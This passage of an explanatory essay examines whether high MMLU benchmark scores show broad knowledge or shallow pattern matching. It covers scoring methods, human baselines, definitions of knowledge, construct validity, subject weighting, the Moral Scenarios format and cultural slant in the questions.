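# Whether high MMLU scores reflect broad knowledge or shallow pattern matching

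## What MMLU tests and how a model is scored

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice exam for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It has almost 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary arithmetic to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in September 2020 in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. For roughly the next four years, almost every developer of a new model quoted its MMLU score, and many readers took the score as a measure of how much the model knew.

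People still disagree about whether high MMLU scores reflect broad knowledge. A model could score well because it has absorbed a lot of medicine, law and history from its training text, or because it has learned shortcuts for choosing between four answers. Much of the disagreement depends on details such as where the questions came from and exactly how a computer marks each answer.

### Why researchers wanted a new test

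The standard test at the time was GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a 2018 collection of short language tasks. Models beat the human score on it within a year. A harder set, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019, and models roughly matched people on it about a year later. Because the same models were still plainly worse than people at language as a whole, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the tests were missing something. Models were mastering tests of common sense almost as fast, and those covered things that nearly every child can do. Meanwhile, developers were training models on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, but no existing test measured what the models had learned from this text about subjects such as contract law or anatomy.

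MMLU therefore covers subjects that people have to study. More unusually, it has no training set. For most earlier benchmarks, researchers first trained a model on a large bank of solved questions from the same source as the test. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure what a model had learned from ordinary text, which is closer to how people learn. In law, for example, fewer than 5,000 questions from the US multistate bar exam are available, while a single legal encyclopedia runs to 164 volumes, so anyone is unlikely to learn the law from practice questions alone. When they trained a small model called RoBERTa on about 2,000 extra law questions, it got 32.8% of the professional law questions right. Adding about 1.6 million summaries of court cases to its training data raised that only to 36.1%.

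Leaving out the training set was also meant to stop models from learning the habits of the people who wrote the questions. A model that trains on thousands of questions from one source can learn, for instance, that the right answer tends to contain certain words, and then do well without understanding much. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that their design removes this worry, but that seems only partly right. The design rules out tricks that a model could learn only from MMLU's own practice questions, but not tricks that work on multiple-choice questions in general, because models train on the web, which is full of such questions.

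Some researchers wanted models to write out their answers, but in 2020 there was no agreed way to grade free text, so Hendrycks and colleagues settled for questions with four answer choices, which a short script can mark.

### The questions

Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free sources online. Some are practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, an entrance test for US graduate schools, or for the US Medical Licensing Examination. Others come from undergraduate courses or from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. So MMLU is mostly a collection of exam questions meant for people, and most were public before the test existed. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-3 had memorised the exact questions and found none.

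The 57 subjects fall into four groups: humanities, social sciences, STEM, and "other", which includes medicine, business and assorted facts about the world. Some fields appear at more than one level. For example, High School Psychology has questions like those in the Advanced Placement exams that American teenagers take, while Professional Psychology uses practice questions for the psychologist licensing exam.

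In testing, an *item* is a question with its four options and its answer key. The *options* are the listed answers, labeled A to D. The *answer key* is the option that the dataset records as correct, whether or not it is. The three options meant to be wrong are *distractors*.

In an easy high school mathematics item, the model has to count the numbers in a list from 25 to 100. The correct answer is 76. One of the wrong options is 75, the result of subtracting 25 from 100 and forgetting to count both ends.

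In one Professional Medicine item, a surgeon removes the thyroid of a 33-year-old man with cancer and ties off several blood vessels on the left side of the neck to control bleeding. Afterwards, the man's blood calcium is too low, and the model must choose which damaged vessel explains this. Working out the answer requires knowing that the parathyroid glands control calcium, that they sit just behind the thyroid, and that most of their blood comes through a branch of an artery called the thyrocervical trunk. A model that had seen the question before, or one very like it, could answer without working it out and would get the same score.

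Hendrycks and colleagues divided the items into three parts. The development set has five items per subject, which serve as worked examples. The validation set has 1,540 items, which researchers can use to tune their settings. The test set, which produces the score, has 14,079 items, with at least 100 in every subject. These add up to 15,904, not the 15,908 their paper gives as the total, and later work generally uses a test set of 14,042 items. The 37-item difference between the test sets could shift a score by at most about a quarter of a percentage point.

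### Marking one item

In the original procedure, the scoring program first builds a prompt, the text that goes into the model. For the calcium item, the prompt starts with a line that introduces multiple-choice questions, with answers, about professional medicine. The five development items for that subject follow, each with its options and correct letter. The calcium item and its options come after them, and the prompt ends with the word "Answer:". A prompt that contains solved examples is a *few-shot prompt* (this one is "five-shot"), and a prompt without any is "zero-shot".

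A language model responds to a prompt with a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The scoring program looks up four of these probabilities, the ones for the letters A, B, C and D, and ignores all the others. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer:

$$\text{answer} = \underset{\ell \in \{A, B, C, D\}}{\arg\max} \; P(\ell \mid \text{prompt})$$

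Suppose the model gives C a probability of 0.30, B 0.25, and A and D 0.10 each, with the rest spread over other tokens. The program records C, which is the correct answer, so the model gets the point, just as it would if C had a probability of 0.99. The model can get the point even when its most likely next token isn't one of the four letters. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a blog post by Hugging Face, a company that hosts and ranks AI models, gives an example where the most likely token is the word "Zygote". The model still gets the point because the correct letter has a higher probability than the other three.

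The worked examples make this less common by showing the model that it should answer with a letter. Five examples raised the score of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, from 37.7% to 43.9%.

The program repeats this for every item in the test set and reports the percentage correct. Each item has equal weight, so subjects with more items count for more. The scoring gives no partial credit and doesn't measure the quality of the model's reasoning or how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

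### Two other ways of marking

A second method uses the whole text of each option. The program calculates how probable the model finds the complete answer, for example "C. Branch of the thyrocervical trunk", by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities of its $n$ tokens:

$$\text{score}(\text{option}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Each extra token lowers the sum, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, so some versions divide the sum by $n$.

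An early release of a popular testing program from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, scored models using the full text of each answer, and Hugging Face used it for a public ranking. People soon noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. When Hugging Face compared the methods on the same questions, the largest LLaMA model got 63.6% by letter probabilities and 48.8% by full answer text. EleutherAI's program has since switched to something close to the original method.

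In the third method, the model writes a response and the evaluator extracts a letter from it. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, adopted this method for HELM, a set of public evaluations at Stanford, because many companies had stopped giving outsiders access to token probabilities. One small problem was that Claude 3, Anthropic's 2024 model, kept replying in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to answer with a single letter. But for the large LLaMA model, the method gave a score of 63.7%, practically the same as using letter probabilities.

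The model can now write out its reasoning before choosing a letter. Under the 2020 procedure, it had to give its answer in one step, immediately after the word "Answer:". Writing out the steps lets it do the arithmetic in a physics item or consider each gland in turn in the calcium item. Scores from 2020 and 2026 therefore don't measure quite the same thing, even if the items are identical.

### The human scores

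Random guessing gets 25%, the *chance level* for four options. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, got 34.5%. That is not far above chance, which suggests that general education and common sense don't help much on these questions.

The third and best-known reference point is an "expert" score of 89.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated this score from existing exam results rather than by giving the test to experts. They looked for the 95th percentile score on each real exam behind the items, which was around 87% for the medical licensing exam. Where they could find no such figure, they made what they call an educated guess. They then combined the scores and guesses into one estimate.

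The decimal point is misleading because the figure could easily be off by several points. A model that scores one or two points higher hasn't clearly exceeded expert performance. The figure is better understood as the score of a large team of strong exam-takers, each answering only the questions in their own field, since nobody is at the 95th percentile in medicine, accounting, law and college physics at once.

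### The scores since 2020

Three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing would produce. The largest version scored 43.9%, the first sign that a model trained on general text could do better than guess. UnifiedQA scored higher in the original paper, at 48.9%, with less than a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its developers had given it extra training on other question-answering datasets, which apparently raised its score a good deal despite its smaller size.

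GPT-3's results were also uneven. It scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, and it did better on college mathematics than on elementary mathematics. It could state the mnemonic for the order of arithmetic operations, yet it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Asked how many chromosomes human body cells contain, it chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The answer is 46, and 23 is the number of *pairs*. Mistakes like these, where the model gives the right answer to a slightly different question, fit the pattern-matching account fairly well. However, students make them too, and GPT-3 is now six years old.

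Scores rose quickly after that. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. In December of that year, Google announced 90.04% for Gemini Ultra, the first published score above the expert estimate. That score required a special procedure in which the model wrote out many lines of reasoning and the program took the majority answer when enough of them agreed. Mai and Liang point out that Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with an ordinary five-shot prompt. Developers' own figures also tended to be slightly high. When Mai and Liang reran 25 models with standard prompts, GPT-4 scored 82.4%, and Claude 3 Opus scored 84.6%, compared with the 86.8% Anthropic had reported.

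OpenAI's o1, a model built to reason at length before answering, passed the estimate by a wider margin in late 2024, scoring 91.8% according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits a curve to the best MMLU score at each date from 2020 to 2025, and the curve levels off at 94%. That ceiling is uncertain, because a straight line, which has no ceiling, fits the same scores almost as well.

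The leading laboratories have mostly stopped publishing scores on the English version of MMLU. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models without one. The most likely reason is that the top models scored too similarly to tell apart, though cost or marketing can also lead a company to drop a test.

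Some laboratories still publish results on translations of MMLU. Cohere's *Global MMLU* covers 42 languages, with human checking. In September 2026 Anthropic reported an average of 94.0% on it for Claude Fable 5.1, against 93.6% for Fable 5 and 92.5% for Opus 5. That average includes languages with comparatively little text online, such as Yoruba and Chichewa, so the English score is probably no lower. Anthropic ran the models at their highest reasoning setting, without tools.

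Long reasoning doesn't seem essential for scores this high, however. On the *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, a smaller multilingual version run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 93.2%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview follows at 92.7% in a mode that answers without reasoning first.

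## What "broad knowledge" and "shallow pattern matching" mean

Both phrases are vague, and people who disagree about MMLU sometimes mean different things by them. Definitions are useful only if they lead to different predictions about how a model will behave when a researcher changes the test.

### Knowledge

A medical student who knows which artery supplies the parathyroid glands can answer the calcium item even if the examiner rewords the question, reorders the options, or removes them. She can also use the fact to answer a question she has never seen, such as which hormone might run low after a surgeon ties off that artery on both sides of the neck.

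In this sense, a model knows a fact to the extent that it still answers correctly after those four changes: new wording, a new order, no options, and a new question that depends on the same fact. One wrong answer doesn't prove ignorance, since people also make mistakes about things they know. For a mathematics item, the model usually has to know a method rather than a fact. *Broad* knowledge is knowledge of this kind across many fields, including the many facts the test never asks about.

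Philosophers have stricter definitions, and *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) works out what five of them would require of a language model. Crispin Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief that is consistent with everything else the believer holds. Robert Nozick adds that the believer needs some justification. Linda Zagzebski requires the belief to come from a real effort to reach the truth, while Timothy Williamson thinks knowledge is too basic to break down into parts. In J. L. Austin's account, the most practical of the five, people know something if they believe it and the belief leads them to other correct and relevant conclusions. The four changes come closest to testing Austin's version.

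The choice of definition can matter. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered correctly that they have fur and lay eggs. But it answered no when asked whether mammals lay eggs, which contradicts its other answers. By Sartwell's standard, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals, but by Austin's it does, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right about nearly every mammal and rarely leads to a mistake. The model would score the point on a multiple-choice item about platypuses under either definition.

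Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% thought the language models of the time didn't have knowledge, and 11% thought they did. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% against and 34% in favour. Sixty percent of the philosophers also disagreed with the Austin-style definition, although the word "useful" in the survey question may have put some of them off. So there is no agreed standard. With the practical definition, we can at least test for knowledge, and like Sartwell's and Nozick's definitions, it excludes lucky guesses.

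### Three kinds of pattern matching

Critics use "pattern matching" to mean several different things. One is exploiting cues in the answer options. If exam writers tend to make the correct option longer or more carefully worded, a test-taker can gain points by choosing such options without reading the question. Another is recalling a question and its answer from a past exam.

The last kind is association between topic words. The calcium item is about thyroid surgery, and only one option, the *thyro*cervical trunk, has a name that starts like "thyroid". Someone who knew no anatomy could choose it for that reason and be right. GPT-3's answer that human body cells have 23 chromosomes looks like association too, since 23 comes up often in text about chromosomes.

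All three are *shallow* because each stops working when the test changes in a particular way. Removing the answer options removes the cues. A remembered answer doesn't help with a new question. Association fails when two questions share their topic words but have different answers.

Recall is the hardest of these to separate from knowledge, because a model trained on a question and its answer may have learned the fact behind it, just as a student may learn the material by working through past papers. The distinction depends on whether the model can use the fact in other contexts.

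Heinzerling and Inui (2020) show how to check in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*. They trained a version of RoBERTa to complete 100,000 sentences like "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm". A model could do this by linking Einstein with Ulm and ignoring the words in between. To prevent that, they added 100,000 sentences about where the same people died (Princeton, for Einstein), so the name alone no longer determined the answer. The model memorised 98% of the sentences.

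Then they changed the wording. Adding an exclamation mark lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Accuracy dropped to 20% when the sentence became "Albert Einstein is from" and to 32% when it became a question. These drops look a lot like rote memory, but after some extra training on the new wordings, with at most 500 examples of each, the model could answer around 90% of the whole set, including facts it had seen only in the old wording. A copy of the model with no earlier training on general text mostly couldn't do this for the least similar wordings. RoBERTa is tiny by current standards, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the control questions, with the same topic words and a different answer, are still a good way to detect association.

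### Four imagined test-takers

It helps to apply these definitions to some test-takers whose abilities are known in advance.

The first is a lookup table that holds every MMLU question with the text of its correct answer. If it finds the exact question, it copies out the answer. Otherwise, it picks an option at random. The second is a skilled guesser who knows nothing about the 57 subjects but can spot enough cues in the options to get 40% right. The third is a half-prepared student who knows half of the answers and guesses the rest at random. (The assumption that a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses at random is called the *know-or-guess model*.) The fourth is an expert who knows every answer but misunderstands the format and writes full sentences that the scoring program can't parse, much as Claude 3 did in Stanford's tests.

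The table gives the percentage each would score, assuming the answer keys are right and someone sensible marks the free-response answers. The guesser's 40% is invented.

| Test | Lookup table | Skilled guesser | Half-prepared student | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU as published | 100 | 40 | 62.5 | 0 |
| Options in a new order | 100 | 40 | 62.5 | 0 |
| Clearer instructions about the format | 100 | 40 | 62.5 | 100 |
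| Question in new words | 25 | 40 | 62.5 | 0 |
| Options without the question | 25 | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Question without the options | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| New four-option questions on the same facts | 25 | 40, or 25 if the cues are gone | 62.5 | 0 |

No single test detects every form of shallow pattern matching. Removing the options defeats the guesser but not the lookup table, which stores the text of each answer. A table that stored only the letters would fail once the options were reordered. One that also matched near copies of its stored questions would survive light rewording, and only new questions would expose it.

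The half-prepared student's score drops from 62.5% to 50% without the options, only because she loses her lucky guesses. She used no shortcuts, so a lower score on free-answer questions doesn't by itself show that a model was exploiting the options.

None of the four test-takers in the table answers by association, which is harder to detect than the table might suggest. Rewording a question usually leaves its topic words in place, and a test-taker that relies on those words can often produce the associated answer even without any options. Detecting this requires questions that share topic words but have different answers, such as where Einstein was born and where he died.

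Real models are presumably mixtures. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers, remembers a further share $r$ from seeing the items before, and guesses the rest:

$$\text{score} = k + r + \frac{1 - k - r}{4}$$

If models guess at random among four options when they don't have an answer, a model that knows 80% of the answers and has memorized another 10% would score 92.5% on average, as would a model that knows 90% and has memorized none. On new questions of the same difficulty, the first would fall to 85% and the second would stay at 92.5%. It is therefore useful to ask how much of a high score comes from knowledge and how much from memorization.

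### Can answers show understanding at all?

Some critics would object that no set of answers can show that a model understands anything. The best-known argument comes from Bender and Koller (2020), who define meaning in *Climbing towards NLU* as the link between language and something outside it, in particular what a speaker is trying to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on text can't learn this link, because text contains only the language side of it.

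To illustrate this, they imagine a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to predict their messages so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them. It manages small talk, but then a bear chases the other islander, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" with the physical object.

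In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues extended the argument to benchmarks. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together according to their probabilities, with no grasp of what they mean. The paper cites studies in which high scores depended on accidental cues in the test. In one, Google's 2018 model BERT did well on a test of understanding arguments, but did no better than chance once researchers added examples that balanced out the words that hinted at the answers. If models can pass language tests this way, high scores may be very weak evidence of understanding.

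Bender and Koller predict that a text-only system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because people keep finding new things to talk about and no stock of memorised replies could cover them all. They don't claim that every test of outputs is useless, but they add that memorised replies might still earn high scores on tests that don't demand perfection. They seem clearly right about this, and MMLU, with its fixed set of public questions, is such a test.

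Their example has held up less well. They gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Any current chatbot gives more usable advice. Bender and Koller could fairly respond that current chatbots learn from images and human feedback as well as text, and they did allow that a system might learn some meaning from such data. But then their argument no longer applies directly to the models with the highest MMLU scores.

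The philosopher John Searle had made a stronger claim in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following rule books. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but nothing inside it does. If Searle is right, even perfect answers don't prove understanding.

The best reply, at least for MMLU, is that knowledge in the practical sense doesn't require understanding. If the room correctly answered every question about anatomy, including reworded and new ones, a surgeon could rely on it. It would be strange to say that the room contained no knowledge of anatomy, even if the person inside understood none of it. Someone who thinks knowledge requires understanding will reject this, and no exam result could change their mind.

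### Is knowledge just another pattern?

The opposite objection is that knowledge and pattern matching are the same thing. A neural network stores everything it learns, facts included, in the same set of numbers, which training adjusts so that the network predicts text better. On this view, a model's knowledge of anatomy is a stored pattern, so it makes no sense to ask whether the model knows things or matches patterns.

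Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) accept much of this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They write that if patterns can be as abstract as you like, more or less everything a model does is pattern matching, and the interesting question is what kind of pattern it uses. They also agree with the critics that a plausible answer doesn't reveal how the model produced it, so they invented tasks in which surface patterns, such as which letters or words usually occur together, point away from the correct answer.

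In one of these, the prompts listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. One version asked for an ordinary English story. Another described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. A model that just echoed its prompt would use the rare pairs about equally often in both. Across 50 stories of each kind from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rare pairs typically made up about 0.2% of all letter pairs in the English stories and 57% in the new language. Two other models also showed a large difference, but a Llama model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions didn't show a reliable one.

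So at least some models can use patterns that depend on what an instruction means. The experiment doesn't measure how often they do this on exam questions, and Zimmerman and colleagues present it only as proof that it can happen.

The objection would also apply to people, who presumably store what they know in the connections between brain cells. Examiners can still tell a student who has learned anatomy from one who has memorised last year's paper. The contrast depends mostly on the word "shallow", which describes how easily a pattern fails when the question changes. A researcher can measure that without knowing how a network stores information.

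### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they tried to measure qualities such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a quality a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the quality its users say it measures.

They give the example of a test whose high scorers get sweatier palms when told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure a tendency to anxiety or academic ambition. To find out which, a psychologist has to look at situations where the two explanations predict different things. Suppose high scorers also seem tense to their friends and think less clearly after painful electric shocks, but their scores are unrelated to their career aims. These results fit anxiety well and make ambition unlikely.

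Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". MMLU scores might be good evidence that one model from 2021 was better than another, but much weaker evidence that a model from 2026 has broad knowledge. They also discuss coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, the test still measures something real, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure of ability. The same applies when developers train a model heavily on exam questions. Low scores can also mislead, as when pupils fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions. The expert in the table is an extreme case.

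Cronbach and Meehl thought that a test deserves more trust when its successful predictions are many and very different in kind than when they are few or all alike. By that standard, results that agree with MMLU are better support if they include free-answer tests and practical tasks than if they come only from other multiple-choice exams.

A test should also agree more with tests of the same thing than with tests of other things. *Convergent validity* is agreement with similar tests, and *discriminant validity* is the lack of agreement with unrelated tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. If scores on one mathematics benchmark track scores on another no better than they track scores on history trivia, it's hard to argue that either benchmark measures mathematics in particular, and both may just measure how good a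 model is at benchmarks.

AI researchers often skip this kind of checking. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, dated 2018 to 2024. A keyword search for language-model benchmarks left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

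Of the papers, 53.4% gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Most (78.2%) defined the quality they wanted to measure, but other researchers would dispute nearly half of those definitions. Only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About 38% took questions from human exams or other existing sources, and 12.3% used only datasets that were easy to get. These figures are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

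Bean and colleagues recommend, among other things, that benchmark designers keep some questions secret and ask the same question in several wordings, but MMLU does neither. Human exams rarely include rewordings, but small changes in wording can affect a model's answers.

### Seven premises

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that models "must possess extensive world knowledge and problem solving ability" to get a high score on MMLU. This is an inference of the sort that Cronbach and Meehl had in mind. It seems to need at least seven premises:

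1. **The questions sample broad knowledge.** If the 57 subjects leave out large areas, or cover mostly what appears in American exams, a high score may reflect something narrower.
2. **The answer keys are right.** Where a key is wrong, a model that knows the answer loses the point.
3. **Luck, position and format earn little.** A model can gain points by guessing, by favouring a letter that happens to be correct more often, or from a prompt that suits it.
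4. **The options alone earn little.** Otherwise, some of the score belongs to the skilled guesser.
5. **Recall of seen items earns little.** Otherwise, some of it belongs to the lookup table.
6. **The knowledge shows outside this format.** People who ask a chatbot about their blood test don't usually supply four options.
7. **The total reflects breadth across fields, and not some other single trait.** A general skill at taking tests, for instance, could raise scores in every subject at once. Researchers have begun to test this statistically, as in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026).

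None of these has to be exactly true. If cues in the options add one point to a score of 93%, the conclusion hardly changes, but if they add twenty, it changes a lot. Errors can also offset each other, leaving a score about right by accident, because wrong answer keys and confusing formats make a model look less knowledgeable than it is, while cues and remembered questions make it look more knowledgeable. Even a model that earned all its points by knowing the answers could lack broad knowledge if the questions cover too little.

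## How broad the 57 subjects are

We can check the first premise, that the questions sample broad knowledge, by looking at what they cover. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted areas that "are important for some people to learn", a criterion that excludes very few subjects. They also remark that 57 is the number of Atari games in an older AI test, so the number probably doesn't come from a theory of how to divide knowledge into subjects.

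### The four groups

STEM has the most subjects, with 19, including mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, computer science, astronomy, electrical engineering and machine learning. The 13 humanities subjects are mostly history, philosophy, religion and law. The 12 social sciences include economics, psychology, public relations and security studies. The remaining 13 subjects, grouped under "Other", include medicine, business, Global Facts (such as poverty rates and life expectancy) and Miscellaneous (such as agriculture and pop culture).

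Some subjects are grouped oddly. Anatomy counts as STEM, but Professional Medicine, Virology and Medical Genetics are in "Other", which Hendrycks and colleagues used for subjects that fit nowhere else or that lacked thousands of free questions. Formal Logic is in the humanities, although its questions look more like mathematics. No group score measures how good a model is at medicine, so anyone who wants to know has to look at the individual subjects.

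The count of 57 also slightly overstates the test's breadth, because several fields appear at more than one level. If mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, computer science, psychology and medicine are each counted once, the total is 48.

The questions in a subject can come from very few sources. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports that most College Biology questions come from a single practice test for the Graduate Record Examination, and most International Law questions come from one textbook. A high score in International Law shows that a model knows what that book covers, but the model may not know the rest of the field.

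Many history questions test reading as much as history. One quotes a long passage from the 1534 Act of Supremacy and asks what the English Parliament wanted to achieve. A careful reader can rule out the option that excludes the king's heirs, because the passage mentions "his heirs and successors". The *MMLU* documentation page for EvalScope, a testing program, lists an average prompt length of 13,421 characters for High School European History and 1,122 for Miscellaneous, including the five worked examples.

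### How much each subject counts

The subjects differ a lot in size. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists the number of test questions in each, and EvalScope gives the same figures. Adding them up by group produces this table:

| Group | Subjects | Questions | Share of subjects | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 19 | 3,153 | 33.3% | 22.5% |
| Humanities | 13 | 4,705 | 22.8% | 33.5% |
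| Social sciences | 12 | 3,077 | 21.1% | 21.9% |
| Other | 13 | 3,107 | 22.8% | 22.1% |

The humanities are so large mainly because of two subjects. Professional Law has 1,534 questions, 10.9% of the test, and Moral Scenarios has 895, or 6.4%. Professional Law alone has more questions than all seven physics, chemistry and biology subjects combined, which have 1,245. Ten subjects, including College Mathematics and Medical Genetics, each have only 100 questions, or 0.7% of the test.

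These differences matter because there are two ways to average the results. Let $n_s$ be the number of questions in subject $s$ and $a_s$ the model's accuracy on them:

$$\text{average by question} = \frac{\sum_s n_s a_s}{\sum_s n_s} \qquad \text{average by subject} = \frac{1}{57}\sum_s a_s$$

A model that scored 60% in Professional Law and 95% in every other subject would average 91.2% across all questions, because law makes up 10.9% of them. Its average across subjects would be 94.4%, because law is only one of the 57.

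The average by question can also hide serious gaps. Suppose a model guesses at random in five subjects (College Mathematics, Abstract Algebra, College Chemistry, Medical Genetics and Business Ethics) and gets 95% in each of the other 52. It would still score 92.5% by question, close to the best published scores, but 88.9% by subject. The average by subject seems clearly better for judging breadth, and a list of all 57 scores is better still.

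Hendrycks and colleagues averaged MMLU scores by question, while Meta averages by subject for its Llama 3.1 models unless it says otherwise. The two methods often give similar scores. Feinn (2024), in *Challenges in Reproducing LLM Evaluation Results*, got 66.6% by question and 67.0% by subject when testing the smallest Llama 3.1 model.

A bigger problem is that some "MMLU" scores leave out most of the test. Mai and Liang note that HELM Lite, a shorter set of Stanford evaluations, used only abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. Those five subjects have 514 questions, less than 4% of the total. Mai and Liang's ranking uses all 57 subjects and reports each one separately.

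Scoring subject areas separately can change which model looks best. According to *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, the top 50 of 1,000 open models by total score would leave out about 22% of the top 50 by STEM score.

### Moral Scenarios

Moral Scenarios has more questions than all the physics and chemistry subjects together, but it covers a much narrower range of material. Each question contains two very short stories, and the test taker judges whether the narrator does something clearly wrong in each, by ordinary American standards in 2020. In one question, the narrator drives very fast on a racetrack in the first story and in the suburbs in the second. The four options are "Wrong, Wrong", "Wrong, Not wrong", "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong".

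To get the point, a model has to judge both stories correctly and match its two judgements to the correct letter. If it judges each story correctly with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, it gets both right with probability $p^2$. A model that is right about 90% of single stories would judge both correctly in 81% of pairs, and one that is right about 80% would do so in 64%.

Early models did badly on Moral Scenarios, and Hendrycks and colleagues took this as a worrying sign that models couldn't predict what people approve of. But they also noted in an appendix that the question format substantially lowered UnifiedQA's score. Other researchers kept treating the subject as a measure of moral reasoning. *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023), for example, used it to test a prompting method meant to improve ethical reasoning. A prompt that makes a model write more before it answers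 could raise the score just by letting the model handle the two stories separately.

Corey Morris found that models did much better on single stories than on the pairs. Some of that difference is expected, since random guessing gets 50% on a yes-or-no question and 25% on a pair. In a more telling experiment from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo did as well on the pairs as on single stories once it could answer in short statements instead of letters. The only other model tested improved too, but still did worse on the pairs. Morris suggests that an option such as "Wrong, Not wrong" has no meaning of its own, so choosing it takes an extra step.

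The problem seems to have shrunk as models improved. Morris reports that the gap disappeared with GPT-4 but remained large for Google's smaller Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap mostly closed when the model reasoned before answering and was moderate when it didn't.

Some mistakes come from the model's moral judgement rather than the format. In an example from *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), the narrator tells a two-year-old to get out and never come back, and the model classifies this as not morally wrong. It then picks the letter that matches its judgements, so the format didn't cause the mistake. There is good evidence that the pairing lowered older models' scores, but it doesn't show that their moral judgement was sound.

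A model that guessed at random on Moral Scenarios and got 95% on the other subjects would score 90.5% overall if every question counted equally. Low scores on this subject therefore make older models' totals understate their knowledge somewhat. A high score on it adds little evidence of breadth, because all 895 questions test the same kind of everyday judgement.

### American and Western knowledge

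Cohere measured how much of the test depends on knowledge of particular places and cultures. For *Global MMLU*, 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 questions, 50 chosen at random from each subject. At least three people marked each question for whether it required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. A question counted as "culturally sensitive" if at least half of them gave it the same label.

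Reviewers classed 792 questions, or 28% of those they reviewed, as culturally sensitive. Among the region labels, 64.5% were for North America and 20.4% for Europe. Among the culture labels, 86.5% were Western, and about three-quarters of those concerned the United States. Only 1.3% were for Latin American cultures and 1.1% for African cultures.

Cohere at one point describes the 28% as questions that require knowledge of Western cultures, but the figure covers every culture and region. If about 85% of those questions are Western, the Western share is closer to 24%. The sample gave every subject equal weight, but the real test leans towards the humanities, where 68% of questions were culturally sensitive, compared with 2% or 3% in STEM. Adjusting for the real size of each group raises the culturally sensitive share to a bit over a third and the Western share to around 30%. These are rough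 estimates, since they assume that large and small subjects in a group are alike.

The labels may also exaggerate the slant. Every sampled question in Moral Scenarios was labeled culturally sensitive, apparently because the wording mentions American standards, though people in most countries would presumably object to some of the acts described, such as speeding through a suburb. Without that subject, the share of questions Cohere labeled culturally sensitive falls from 28% to about 26%.

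Cohere then ranked 14 models from 2024 on the culturally sensitive questions and on the others, and compared each ranking with the one for the whole sample. Across 42 languages, the culturally sensitive questions produced an average of 5.7 rank changes per language, and the others produced 3.4. In English, no model moved by more than one place.

Some of this difference is probably due to chance. There were 792 culturally sensitive questions and 2,058 others, and a smaller set gives a noisier ranking. The larger set also makes up most of the sample used for comparison, so their rankings were bound to be similar. But in a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind, Cohere found that rankings still moved more on the culturally sensitive ones, particularly in languages with little text online. The slant is a problem for comparing models across languages, but it seems to have changed English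 rankings very little.

### What the test leaves out

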